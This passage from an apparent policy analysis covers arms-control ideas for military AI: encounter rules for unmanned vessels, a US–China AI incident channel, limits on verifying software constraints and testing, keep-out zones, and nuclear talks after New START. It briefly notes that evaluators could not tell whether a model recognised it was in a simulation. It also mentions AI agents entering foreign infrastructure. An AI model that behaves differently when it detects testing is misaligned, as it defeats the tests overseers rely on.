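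These practices address specification failure more directly than a promise about nuclear launch does, because good tests can reveal some omissions before a system enters service. Rivals can see very little of this work. A government that skips it gets its systems sooner but has more accidents, so its incentive to cheat depends on how much it fears those accidents.

The first version of the declaration also committed states to human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that passage before other governments endorsed the text. The rest may not constrain the Pentagon much, since Hegseth's January strategy allows waivers that seem to cover a political promise about testing.

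### Rules for encounters

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under it, captains had to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their manoeuvres, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. Each side also had to announce dangerous activities at sea several days in advance, and naval officers met every year to discuss complaints.

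The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or require it to explain what they were doing. A captain could see from the bridge whether the other ship was complying, and neither navy gained much by aiming guns for show. But the rules could not stop a ship from breaking them under orders. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over territorial waters.

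*AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2021) proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement for autonomous systems. It could set out how close unmanned craft may come to each other, how they identify themselves and which one gives way. Such an agreement would address the inadvertent escalation that can follow when two navies announce separate rules for the same strait.

A captain who sees that following a rule will cause a collision can break the rule. An unmanned boat needs a further rule for that case, and perhaps another for when a fishing boat is in the way. The agreement would therefore be incomplete in much the same way as the boats' orders, so the annual meeting might be the most useful part of the agreement. A's officers could show recordings in which B's boats turned away too late, and B could correct the software without telling A how it works.

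The United States and China already hold meetings suitable for negotiating such agreements. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that their maritime working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, and that another group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about accident prevention, and rules for unmanned craft would be an obvious addition to it. Progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

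### The US–China incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, meant to help when one side's AI does something the other might mistake for a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end.

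A government that had ordered the attack could use the channel to claim that it was an accident and so delay the other side's response. Suppose the victim thinks that a deliberate attack and an accident are equally likely. It expects a government to send a reassuring message 90 per cent of the time after an accident and 60 per cent of the time after an attack it ordered. The message then lowers the victim's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

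Practical help would be more convincing. The sender could list the computers that its agent had entered, hand over the stolen passwords and explain how to shut the agent out. If governments would do this after 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, receiving such help would lower the chance that the attack was deliberate to about 8 per cent. The channel would be much more useful if the two sides agreed in advance what technical help a government should offer. They could agree on this without discussing any system's objective. The sender would still have to notice that its own agent was responsible before it could help.

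It is also uncertain who would answer. US Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue in September, and both governments prepared the next one through their trade talks, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). Bessent can promise to pass on a warning, but he does not command a cyber unit. In a fast incident, the warning would have to reach someone who could stop the agent.

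It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had said the dialogue would meet by then, and the Taiwanese report gave the date as the 27th. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had happened.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Xi did raise AI safety at the summit, so officials may count it as part of the dialogue. Sharing a test method reveals less than sharing a model, so the two sides may agree to share testing practices more easily than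 they would agree to inspections.

### Why limits on software are hard to verify

The owner of a system can usually remove a software limit as easily as it added one. Suppose A's inspectors visit B's 200 patrol boats and confirm that none can fire without an officer's approval. B could remove that limit the same evening with a software update sent by satellite. If B had instead filled its missile silos with concrete, it would need months to rebuild them, and A would probably see the work in satellite images.

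Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that would almost certainly change if anybody altered the file. They would have to check it again during a crisis, when B would be least willing to let a foreign device read its boats' computers. A might also suspect that the computer B presented was not the one controlling the boat. Even a matching fingerprint would not show whether an officer had approved every attack for the next 30 days, because that approval would not change the software.

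Tests cannot show that a model will never escalate. As with the patrol boats, if 10,000 simulations produce no attacks, the attack rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If 2,000 systems with that rate each made 50 decisions a day in a 30-day crisis, they would make 3 million decisions and launch about 900 attacks.

Engineers would need about 9 million tests without an attack to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 3 million. A rate just below that limit would still produce nearly one attack on average. The tests would also have to resemble the crisis, and the model would have to behave the same way in both. AISI was unsure whether GPT-6 Astra had recognised that it was in a simulation, and an arms inspector would have the same doubt about their own tests.

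Human approval takes time, which a rival can measure. If B's missile battery replies to an attack within half a second, nobody could have considered the decision. An agreement could require a delay of at least two minutes, and A could time B's replies. A still could not tell whether an officer had used the two minutes or the program had just waited, but the delay would be useful either way because it would give both governments time to intervene.

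### Limits that show from outside

A keep-out zone is easier to check because radar and satellites can detect a large vessel inside it. A breach also gives the other side some warning. The warning time depends on speed, as these round figures for a 60-kilometre-wide zone show.

| System | Speed | Time to cross the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned boat | 40 km/h | 90 minutes |
| Propeller drone | 180 km/h | 20 minutes |
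| Cruise missile | 900 km/h | 4 minutes |

Ninety minutes gives a government time to telephone the other side and ask whether the boat is lost, while four minutes is barely enough to confirm the radar track. A 60-kilometre zone gives little protection against a deliberate attack if the boats carry missiles with a 200-kilometre range, but it might still prevent an accidental attack by boats whose software reacts only to nearby craft. Cyber agents have no equivalent distance to cross.

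Limits on numbers mainly guard against a large surprise attack. Satellites can count big unmanned ships in harbour, but not small drones hidden in a warehouse or a lorry. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones it had hidden in lorries deep inside Russia. A limit on autonomous ships also has to cover remotely piloted ones, because the two can look the same. Navies that want remotely piloted ships for harmless jobs might find this too restrictive.

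Advance notice makes it less likely that an exercise or weapons test will look like an attack. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches of their long-range ballistic missiles at least a day ahead. A navy could similarly announce where and when it will exercise with unmanned vessels and how many it will use, so that others can compare the notice with what they see. A state could still disguise an attack as an exercise, as Egypt did before attacking Israel in October 1973. Notice is therefore safer when combined with a keep-out zone, because even a false exercise would then have to start some distance away.

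### Nuclear arms control after New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, supported by regular data exchanges. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

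Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits, with just over 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Three-way limits are also harder in principle, because if each state insists on having as many warheads as the other two combined, no numbers above zero will satisfy all three. Governments would have to accept something less, such as equal numbers and a promise that no two would combine against the third.

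Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks on 19 November. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement included no steps towards limits. The United States had last met with China on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and had broken off stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Xi also suggested a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers.

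China's position may have softened slightly, though the evidence is weak. Kang writes that Beijing still wants deep American and Russian cuts before it accepts limits, but the Arms Control Association notes that Xi did not repeat this demand in his statement before the meeting.

Perry World House doubts that governments can adapt Cold War arms control to three large nuclear powers and thinks agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach. Easier agreement is plausible for promises that require governments to give up little, such as keeping people in charge of launches. But such agreements would not replace New START, which expired in February 2026, because they would not let the United States and Russia count each other's missiles.

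### Whether such agreements bind only the cautious side

Critics can reasonably argue that an honest government will follow these rules while a dishonest one ignores them. Liao says China's armed forces have tried to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. If the United States made every strike wait for an officer while China only claimed to do so, China would gain speed and Washington might never find out. This objection is a good reason not to rely on promises whose breach is hard to detect when cheating would bring a large advantage. It is weaker against keep-out zones or rules for encounters, because a navy that saw its rival break them could stop following them too.

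An agreement can also make leaders feel safer than they are. If officials believed that human approval had solved the problem, they might spend less on training approvers. Even with human approval, a chatbot's error nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship. Similarly, a government with an incident channel might wait for an explanation when it should be disconnecting its power stations from the internet.

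Perry World House considers it an overstated objection that AI may change too quickly for any agreement to keep up, because an agreement only has to keep pace with military adoption, which is slow. It adds that commercial developers' testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. A rule about distance or notice also continues to apply when a new model replaces an old one.

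The main reply to the first objection is that states fear accidents with their own systems. A government wants to prevent an accidental launch of its own missiles whether or not it can monitor its rival. Some restraint can therefore last without verification, if governments know how dangerous their own systems are.

In *AI and the Future of National Security* (September 2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed over 100 national-security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable. They preferred not to make general-purpose, highly autonomous systems a priority, and to lean towards caution when balancing speed and safety. They also agreed that government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. If a government cannot test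 its own systems properly, it is also poorly placed to judge a rival's systems.

The foreword, which Shanahan wrote with the institute's chief executive, identifies one existing red line. Policy has kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but not out of the warning and advice that precede them.

The survey is a rough guide to opinion. With about 100 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points on an evenly split question. People who agree to answer questions about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, supported the project, although the think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The results cannot show where Chinese or Russian officials would draw a red line.

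Worry does not always lead to restraint. According to the foreword, practitioners have largely reached the right judgement, but this has not been enough to make their institutions act on it. Leaders may also weigh the risks differently. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.
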